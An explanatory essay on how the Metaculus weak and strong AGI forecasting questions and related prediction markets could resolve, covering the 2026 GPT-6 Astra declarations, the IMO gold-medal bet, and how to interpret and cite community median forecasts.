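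A resolver could apply the same questions to a developer's statement. A credible statement should at least name the system's version, give a result for each component and describe the conditions well enough for an outsider to repeat the test. The creator of the market on the year of AGI is more suspicious, and promises to "err on the side of disbelieving" company leaders.

#### Let a committee judge what the system could do

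A committee can decide the question from indirect evidence even if nobody runs the test. The strong question provides for a vote, and the judges of the Marcus–Brundage bet have a similar power.

When judges decide whether an untested system would pass, forecasters may end up predicting the judges' opinions instead of the system's abilities. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader asked whether the market could resolve "yes" if experts thought a system would pass the Turing test but nobody had tried. The creator said yes, as long as most industry experts and the creator agreed that it was weak AGI, and promised to use "common sense" about whether there was a consensus. The creator expected AI to qualify but was betting on "no" because the experts might not recognise it. Another trader asked what would happen if experts declared weak AGI while *Montezuma's Revenge* remained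 unsolved, and the creator doesn't seem to have answered.

OpenAI and Microsoft planned to use a panel for a decision with much more at stake. Under a deal that OpenAI announced in October 2025, independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until they did. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. According to Willison's history of the clause, the companies dropped it in April 2026, and the payments now run through 2030 regardless of any AGI declaration. The companies may have had other reasons for the change, but it suggests that they preferred a fixed end date to the verdict of even a well-funded panel.

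#### Accept an equivalent test

The weak question already allows some substitutes for its Turing test and Winograd data set, and the strong question allows some for its model car.

People disagree about what counts as equivalent, though. When Jones and Bergen reported GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations, one trader on *AGI When?* called it strong evidence that AI could pass the full two-hour test, or would very soon. Another, who had tried the online version, thought it was not a high-quality test because the participants were "not exactly smart".

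A harder test of the same ability is a safer substitute than an easier one. A model that solves nearly all of FrontierMath can surely do SAT mathematics. But the SAT component also requires the system to read images of the pages, so the resolver would still need separate evidence that it can do so.

#### Commission the test

The resolver could pay someone to run the missing tests. This produces real evidence, and doing it every year keeps the error in the resolution date to about a year. The written benchmarks would be cheap to run, and the Turing test would be affordable.

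A failed run is harder to interpret than a successful one, because better prompts or a better harness might have led to a pass. The most capable models may also be unavailable to outsiders. A platform that both designs the test and rules on the result has a lot of influence over the outcome, so it should publish the procedure before running the test.

The Kurzweil–Kapor bet may lead to such a test. One trader on *AGI When?* understood that Long Bets, which hosts the bet, had committed to organising one in 2029. The same trader expected the computer to lose, because no company would train an AI to lie that well. Another thought Kurzweil or Kapor would more likely concede without a test, and predicted chaos on the prediction markets that refer to the bet.

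#### Annul the question

Annulment cancels a question, so nobody gains or loses. It is the right remedy if the criteria turn out to contradict themselves. But annulling a question because nobody ran a test makes every forecast conditional on someone running it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to pass the test by 2030. If it can, there is a 60% chance that someone will run the test. If it can't, the chance is only 10%, because developers rarely stage tests they expect to fail. The chance of a public pass is therefore 30%. But if the platform annuls the question whenever nobody runs the test, a forecaster should answer 86%, because the total chance that someone runs the test is 35%, and 30 divided by 35 is about 86%. The annulment rule makes the forecast much higher even though forecasters' beliefs about AI are the same.

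Traders also dislike losing profits they have made. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* records that when some AGI markets lost their creator, one trader argued strongly against annulling them. If a platform might cancel gains years later, people have less reason to forecast distant events.

### The declarations of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that people might later look back and say AGI was created at about this time. He added, "I think it might be about this model," according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) reports that the speech ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

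Brockman's remark about Astra is a guess about how people will see the model in a few years. He named none of the eight components and did not say that Astra meets the listed criteria. Bauschard calls the remark a historical claim, and contrasts it with saying that OpenAI had measured AGI and Astra had passed. Brockman also described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept, which is close to the opposite of a set of tests.

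Even a blunt announcement that Astra was AGI wouldn't be enough to resolve the Metaculus questions, because they aren't about whether a developer believes it has built AGI. Other questions are about developers' claims, such as a Manifold market on whether the AI company xAI will announce AGI before 2027. That market requires an official statement explicitly claiming that xAI has achieved AGI, which is easy for a resolver to check because the statement is itself the event being forecast. Brockman's "might be" would probably fall short even under this rule.

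Jensen Huang's declaration that AGI had arrived is further from meeting the criteria. He didn't define AGI, and his company, Nvidia, makes chips that AI companies use but didn't develop Astra. The statement route depends on developers because they know what their own system has done. Nvidia also benefits when people expect more from AI, so a resolver has little reason to treat Huang as either an insider or a neutral judge.

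Forrester, a research and advisory firm, came closer to good practice. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), its analysts compared Astra with a definition they had published 13 months earlier and concluded that it had reached the first of four stages of AGI. Fixing the standard in advance prevents analysts from choosing one to suit the result. But the standard is Forrester's own, so meeting it doesn't directly show whether Astra would pass the MMLU or model car tests.

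Bauschard looked at much the same evidence and settled on "proto-AGI". Live Science reported that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. Aguilera Briones would expect this kind of disagreement. That paper uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many intellectual tasks. The evidence could support the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a full psychological profile or on efficient learning. Economic definitions required employment evidence that didn't exist.

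OpenAI could still make a qualifying statement. For the weak question, it would have to report Astra's results on Winograd schemas and a scanned SAT paper from the right period, disclose the relevant training data, document a run at *Montezuma's Revenge* and hold a Turing test with well-informed judges. For the strong question, OpenAI would also need a robot.

### Has either question resolved or changed?

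Neither question appears to have resolved by early December 2026. A Manifold market that closes when the strong question does was still open in April, and press coverage of the September declarations doesn't seem to mention either question resolving. The criteria don't appear to have changed either, though a small edit to the wording would be much easier to miss than a resolution.

The table applies each route to the evidence as of late 2026. It leaves out annulment because both questions can still resolve in other ways.

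| Route | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | No single system has a qualifying set of four results | No robot has built the car |
| Developer's statement | None that covers the components | None that covers the components |
| Committee | Could reasonably vote either way | Would have to vote no |
| Equivalent test | Possible, if the resolver accepts Turing tests with lay judges | No comparable robot build |
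| Commissioned test | Feasible within weeks | Feasible, except for the car |

Forecasters have argued about this for years, usually without agreeing on what would count as passing. After Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, one forum user asked why people were still forecasting the weak question. But in 2024, another user thought the community median for that question, then about 2027, was far too early because of chatbots' refusals and the limit on SAT exams in the training data. A third replied that the questions were bad, since a system might meet the criteria without replacing office workers, or change the world before anyone recorded a pass.

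The first user was thinking about ability and the second about the written conditions. The evidence available in late 2026 favors the second user's argument about resolution. AI has improved greatly since that exchange, but the practical obstacles have barely changed.

### Letter and spirit in the Olympiad markets

A dispute over a mathematics contest shows how a resolver can handle the same tension. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both researchers on AI risk, about whether an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 International Mathematical Olympiads would be able to win a gold medal in it. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

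They based the terms on an existing challenge that required developers to release the AI's code before the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could prevent a "yes" even if the ability existed. He made his forecast about the ability alone, so the two had written down slightly different events from the start.

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve "yes" if either of the two researchers acknowledged a success. In early 2025 a trader suggested testing OpenAI's new o3-mini on the 2024 problems. The trader thought a gold-medal score within the time limit would settle the bet "at least in spirit", provided OpenAI confirmed that the model hadn't seen the problems. Another trader pointed out that the AI had to exist before the contest. A third worried that one of the researchers would eventually accept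 the result in spirit but admit defeat by the letter, leaving it unclear how the market should resolve.

Christiano then ruled that only the 2025 contest would count, and only for an AI built before it. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) later pointed readers to a thorough operationalization from Christiano. Because the ruling came before the result, nobody could say that Christiano was choosing an interpretation to win. But a trader on the same Manifold market still feared that a company would train on the 2025 problems, claim to have filtered them out, and persuade one of the two researchers to accept the claim.

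In July 2025 OpenAI and Google reported gold-medal results. One forum user thought OpenAI's result came very close to meeting the terms of the bet but didn't yet do so, while another said it clearly showed that the technical ability existed. Manifold resolved the market "yes" on 9 December, with Christiano's confirmation, more than four months after the contest. Such a delay doesn't affect a yes-or-no question but could matter in a question about dates.

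Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved "no" on 29 July. Its criteria required a model that the public could already use, and no such model came close to gold in tests by the evaluation project MathArena. The resolver considered whether a clever prompt might have done better, but decided that nobody could have closed such a large gap without knowing the solutions. If someone later found a prompt that won gold on the 2025 problems and also worked on the 2026 ones, the resolver would admit the error and pay each "yes" bettor twice what they would have won. This is a sensible way to treat a hypothetical pass, because the 2026 problems guard against prompts that fit only the 2025 ones.

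Both verdicts were correct, since the two markets were about different events. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* had earlier suggested that different criteria explained why the probability was about 30% on real-money markets when it was about 70% on Manifold. One market with $1 million of trades listed two particular prize schemes as its only sources, and "yes" shares there fell to a tenth of a cent.

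Many forecasters find such outcomes infuriating. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction platforms constantly catch people out by "gaming resolution criteria". But a resolver who follows the spirit of a question has to say whose understanding of it counts. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, avoid this difficulty by telling their resolver that the written criteria always override "reasonable interpretations". This makes verdicts predictable, which matters most once people have made their forecasts. It would also oblige a resolver to fail someone who answered every MMLU virology question correctly, because the answer key contains errors.

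The Olympiad dispute was easier to settle than a dispute over the AGI questions would be. The contest took place on schedule regardless of the forecasts, and Christiano was available to explain the bet. But no one holds a yearly adversarial Turing test or model-car trial, and Barnett now considers the strong question's criteria out of date.

### Leaving AGI to the creator's judgment

Some market creators reserve the final decision for themselves so that a technicality can't settle the question. In the market on the year of AGI, for example, the creator treats a long adversarial Turing test as necessary but not sufficient, and would reject the outcome if judges recognised the AI because it was too smart or too fast.

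When a trader objected that an honest AI would fail by admitting what it was, the creator suggested that the human participants also pretend to be AI systems. Judges would then learn nothing by asking who was an AI. A resolver bound by fixed criteria couldn't make this clever change. However, the creator also bets on the market. They have promised to explain their reasoning and to hand the decision to someone else if necessary.

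This kind of judgement requires the judge to stay around. A user called RemNi created a long series of markets on whether AGI would arrive before various years, with a broad definition that included learning quickly and learning from experience. RemNi then deleted the account. A Manifold moderator proposed using the criteria of *AGI When?* for the AGI markets. Traders objected that a Turing test was a poor measure of AGI, and some had apparently bet on "no" because they believed RemNi would never accept one.

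The moderator suggested another standard, the "drop-in remote worker", meaning AI that a company could use in place of a remote employee. One trader considered this too weak because such a worker might not learn quickly. The moderator expected the remote-worker standard to be harder to meet than the Turing test, and had openly disclosed heavy bets against AGI arriving soon. The moderator therefore stood to gain from the stricter standard, and disclosing the bets did not remove that conflict of interest.

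The Manifold question *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI* leaves the decision to the public instead. Its creator plans to ask the same question every January until more than half of respondents say that AGI existed in the previous year. This method needs no definition or test, and it adapts to changes in how people use the word. But it measures the opinions of whoever answers the poll, and it still depends on one person to run it each year. A question that could stay open for decades should name a successor who can resolve it if its author leaves.

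## Reading a forecast on a bundled question

In February 2026 the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that the strong question would resolve by 2029, and a 50% chance by 2033. These figures come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts published by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours and written by its co-founder Benjamin Todd. People tend to shorten such figures to "Metaculus predicts AGI in 2033", which leaves out most of the information.

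### What the median does and does not mean

Forecasters can give a median of 2033 and still put much of the probability on dates far from it. In early 2025, the strong question's median was the middle of 2030, but the middle half of the probability ran from December 2026 to March 2039, and another quarter was on later dates.

With such a long tail, the mean date is usually later than the median, so it matters which one a writer quotes. Todd's review describes the same fall in the forecast with "mean" in a chart caption and "median" in the text.

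The median is an estimate of when the question will resolve, not of when AI will be able to pass the tests. The resolution date also depends on when someone produces evidence that a resolver accepts.

The Metaculus community's record on AI gives little reason for extra trust. One forum user tallied the Brier scores of resolved Metaculus questions. On 13 questions about AI, community forecasts made a year ahead averaged 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. The average for 334 questions on all topics was 0.145. Thirteen questions are too few to show that the community is bad at forecasting AI, but they also don't show that it can predict the date of an event seven years away.

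### The medians since 2020

Several writers recorded the medians as they changed. Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) and its commenters noted early swings in the weak question's median. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives both medians for the day the 2022 tournament closed, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* gives both for July 2023. Todd gives the strong question's medians for December 2024 and February 2026. The latest median for the weak question comes from a personal website, Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026).

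| Date of forecast | Weak question's median | Strong question's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 early in the year; 2032 in August | About 2070 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| April 2022 | 2036 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | 2033 |

The strong question's median fell by nearly 40 years in the roughly three years before mid-2023, then barely moved until the end of 2024. By February 2026 the median date was two years later than in December 2024, but the event was still about seven years away.

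Part of that two-year rise may not reflect any change of mind about AI, because a forecaster who learned in 2025 only that the question was still open should have moved their median later. The early 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve before the end of 2026. Suppose 10 percentage points of that were for 2025. Once 2025 had passed without a resolution, those 10 points had to be removed and the other 90 scaled up to 100. The new median is then the date by which the old forecast had reached 10 + 45 = 55%. The old forecast took almost nine years to climb from 50% to 75%, or about three points a year, so the median would move later by up to 1.7 years.

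The February 2026 figures seem to be the latest in independent reports for either question, and they are probably out of date. The forecasting company FutureSearch compared well-known forecasters' timelines and found that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. GPT-6 Astra came out five months after that.

### Why a median moves

#### Progress in AI

The obvious reason for a median to fall is that AI has improved faster than people expected. Leong attributed the weak question's six-year drop in April 2022 to recent research papers. A commenter suggested that the median rose in 2021 because OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4, then fell when Google released PaLM, a language model that seemed about as good.

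Such explanations are easy to produce afterwards and hard to check. In the comments on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, a 2023 forum post, one reader noticed that the fall seemed to start in December 2021, before PaLM and the other important models of 2022. Another reader found that, in forecasts made since the start of 2022, AGI had been getting 16 years closer every year, a rate that implied it would arrive on 31 October 2023.

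#### Changes in the criteria

New criteria can move the median forecast even if AI and the forecasters stay the same. The apparent addition of APPS to the strong question may have had this effect.

#### Expected delay

Forecasters also change their minds about how long testing and resolution will take. In 2022, someone forecasting on the weak question said their main doubt was whether anyone would try to combine language tasks and game playing in a single system. The question might resolve long after AI could have passed if researchers never found that combination interesting. Then DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm, and the forecaster moved their estimate from 2034 to 2026. Most of that eight-year change seems to reflect a new belief about what researchers would choose to build, rather than about how capable AI was.

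People can misjudge this delay. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Many of those who explained their forecasts for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. That was one reason the median forecast was only 62%, when the best published score was 82%.

#### A different group of forecasters

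In the month before Leong's post, the number of people forecasting on the weak question rose from 284 to 354. A commenter asked whether the earlier forecasters had changed their minds or the newcomers expected AGI sooner.

The newcomers could have caused the whole drop. Suppose every forecaster counts equally, nobody in the original group changes their date, and all 70 newcomers choose dates before 2036. The median of the combined 354 forecasters is then the date by which 107 of the original 284, or about 38%, expected AGI. If that date was 2036, the median would fall from 2042 to 2036. In practice, recent forecasts count for more, so a smaller group of newcomers could have the same effect.

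The group has kept changing. Todd counted over 1,000 responses to the strong question in December 2024 and nearly 2,000 in February 2026. Todd also suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. The survey that Epoch AI analysed shows how much this can affect forecasts. Its respondents came mainly from social media and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, compared with a median of 2047 in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

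Enthusiasts aren't necessarily worse forecasters, though. In the same survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmark scores about as well as everyone else. A platform could separate the effect of newcomers from the effect of people changing their minds by also publishing the median for people who had forecast at both dates.

### If the ability arrives three years before the resolution

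Suppose a forecaster, Ana, gives a 25% chance that one system will be able to pass all four tests by the end of 2027, 50% by 2029, 60% by 2030, 70% by 2032, and 80% by 2035. She also expects resolution to take another three years, because someone has to stage the Turing test and publish the result. Her forecast for the question is therefore her forecast for the ability, shifted three years later.

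| By the end of | Chance that a capable system exists | Chance that the question has resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 25% |
| 2032 | 70% | 50% |
| 2035 | 80% | 70% |

If a capable system appears in 2029 and the question resolves in 2032, Ana's median of 2032 is exactly right, but an official who read it as the date the ability arrives would expect the ability three years too late. The official would also mistake Ana's 25% chance that the question resolves by 2030 for the chance that a capable system exists by then, which Ana puts at 60%.

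Suppose Ben agrees with Ana about AI but doesn't read the criteria, so he enters 2029. If half the community forecasts like Ana and half like Ben, the community median will be between 2029 and 2032, and it won't be a good estimate of either event's date.

Suppose that in 2028 a university promises to hold the Turing test every year. Ana now expects a delay of one year instead of three, so she moves her median from 2032 to 2030. On a graph of her median, this shift looks the same as one caused by faster progress in AI.

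### Do forecasters answer the headline?

Critics have long suspected that many people forecast like Ben. In a 2024 forum discussion, one user said it was unclear whether people were predicting when the criteria would be met or when their own idea of AGI would arrive. Another replied that users of a leading forecasting site should be reading the criteria, and called forecasting on a general feeling about AGI a sign of "epistemic rot".

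There is good evidence from outside Metaculus that a label can change people's answers. The survey that followed the 2022 tournament defined transformative AI as any scenario in which the world's GDP in one year exceeds 115% of its previous annual record. The median AI specialist gave this a 15% chance of happening by 2070. The same survey also asked, without mentioning AI, whether GDP would ever grow that much by 2100, and the specialists' median was 5%. The chance for 2100 can't be lower than the chance for 2070, because growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Experts as a whole gave 16% and 10% on the two questions, and superforecasters gave 3.8% and 3%.

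The words "transformative AI" seem to have made people give higher probabilities than the definition alone did. Only 23 specialists answered, and the survey didn't reward accuracy, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But critics say people who forecast on the AGI questions make the same mistake of letting the label influence their probabilities.

Some people overlook a question's details even when someone will check their forecasts. In the 2025 survey, participants predicted the best score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The survey's notes implied a maximum of about 1.82, but some forecasts exceeded it. Epoch AI suspects that these participants hadn't considered the limit.

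The Metaculus forecasts have also been hard to reconcile. In a discussion of *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a reader was puzzled that the community expected an 11-year gap between the weak and strong questions, but expected superintelligence only about 10 months after the first AGI. Superintelligence should have little trouble with the strong bundle. Robot hardware and slow testing could explain some of the gap, and different people may have answered each question. Still, the simplest explanation is that "AGI" meant the four easy tests in one question and something far more powerful in another. The gap between the weak and strong medians has since shrunk to about five years.

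The reaction to Gato shows that at least some forecasters read the criteria, so the medians probably mix both kinds of answer. Nobody seems to have measured the proportions. Metaculus could do so by showing half of its forecasters the same criteria under a neutral title, such as "When will one system pass these four tests?"

### Too strict and too lax

Todd thinks that even a forecaster who follows the strong question's criteria exactly is predicting the wrong event. The criteria are too strict because they require robotics, and too lax because they don't require AI to pursue long projects or have new scientific insights.

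For someone who cares about remote work, these two faults push the date in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. If AI can do remote jobs in 2029 but no robot builds the model car until 2034, the question resolves five years too late. The laxness matters only if the robot succeeds before AI can do remote jobs. For example, if the robot succeeds in 2029 and long projects remain too difficult for AI until 2034, the question resolves five years too early.

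Events in 2026 have weakened the complaint about laxness. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open mathematics problems by October. AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September, though formal validation could take several years. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey hadn't expected anything like that until about 2054. AI has therefore had important new insights before any robot has come close to building the car.

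How well AI handles long, untidy work is less settled. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), a podcast episode recorded in July, Rob Wiblin calls the gap between clean tests and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure this gap include putting AI managers in charge of a real shop and café, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

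A definition based on work can give a much later date, even if it excludes physical tasks. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts for AI that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

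Those medians are conditional. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI existed before 2100, and 2050 is the median if that happens. For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional chance must be 50/80, or 62.5%. Their conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057, 24 years after the strong question's median. Some of the difference comes from the definition and some from the choice of forecasters, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

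### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament makes it easier to separate the effect of the question from the effect of who answers it, because a different group of forecasters answered a question similar to the Metaculus ones. The tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but only some of them forecast the date of advanced AI.

| Group | People who answered | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
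|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI specialists among the experts | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

Todd's review describes the tournament's definition as the same as Metaculus's, but the tournament used *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of the robot task and set no fixed scores for academic questions or programming. Its organisers considered their version harder than the weak bundle and easier than the strong one. Todd's table also lists the same definition for Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. Their forecast, however, was about a single adversarial Turing test against a very capable person with access to experts.

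Correcting this makes the disagreement larger. When the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak bundle and 2040 for the strong one. If only the wording mattered, the tournament's medians should have been between those dates. But the superforecasters' date for the easier event was 20 years later than Metaculus's date for the harder one, so the difference must have come mainly from the forecasters and how they worked.

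ChatGPT's release can't have caused that gap either, because both sets of medians predate it. It came out a month after the tournament closed, so it may have caused some of the difference between the tournament's medians and later ones on Metaculus.

The tournament couldn't wait until 2060 to score long-range forecasts, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Participants also discussed their forecasts in teams. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' medians shrank by 38%, while that of the AI specialists grew by 35%. The superforecasters' agreement therefore comes partly from discussion, and possibly from the scoring, so it shouldn't count as more than 30 independent judgements.

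Teams that expected a later date argued that larger models might stop improving, that training data might run out, and that past predictions about AI had been poor. Some also thought Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Teams that expected an earlier date pointed to the pace of recent progress, and to Gato as evidence that one system could learn many tasks.

The superforecasters' date now looks far too late. Their 5th percentile was 2035, so they considered an earlier arrival very unlikely. As of late 2026, GPT-6 Astra seems to have most of the required abilities, and the Turing test is the main remaining obstacle. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months by more than experts did. That comparison covers benchmarks and company revenue over short periods, but it fits the pattern in the tournament.

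### How to cite a date from a bundled question

1. Name the question and say when people made the forecast. A median from February 2026 is old by December.
2. Give a second point on the forecast, such as the date with a 25% chance, so that readers can see how uncertain it is.
3. Describe the event instead of calling it AGI. For example: "In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance by 2029, and a 50% chance by 2033, that one system would meet four criteria, which include a two-hour Turing test and building a model car."
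4. To estimate when the ability will arrive, make a separate estimate of the delay in testing and resolution, and state it.
5. Before treating a change in the median as news about AI, check whether the criteria changed, how many forecasters joined, and how much of the change comes from time passing without a resolution.
6. Before comparing two forecasts, read both sets of criteria, and check whether either date is conditional on the event happening at all.
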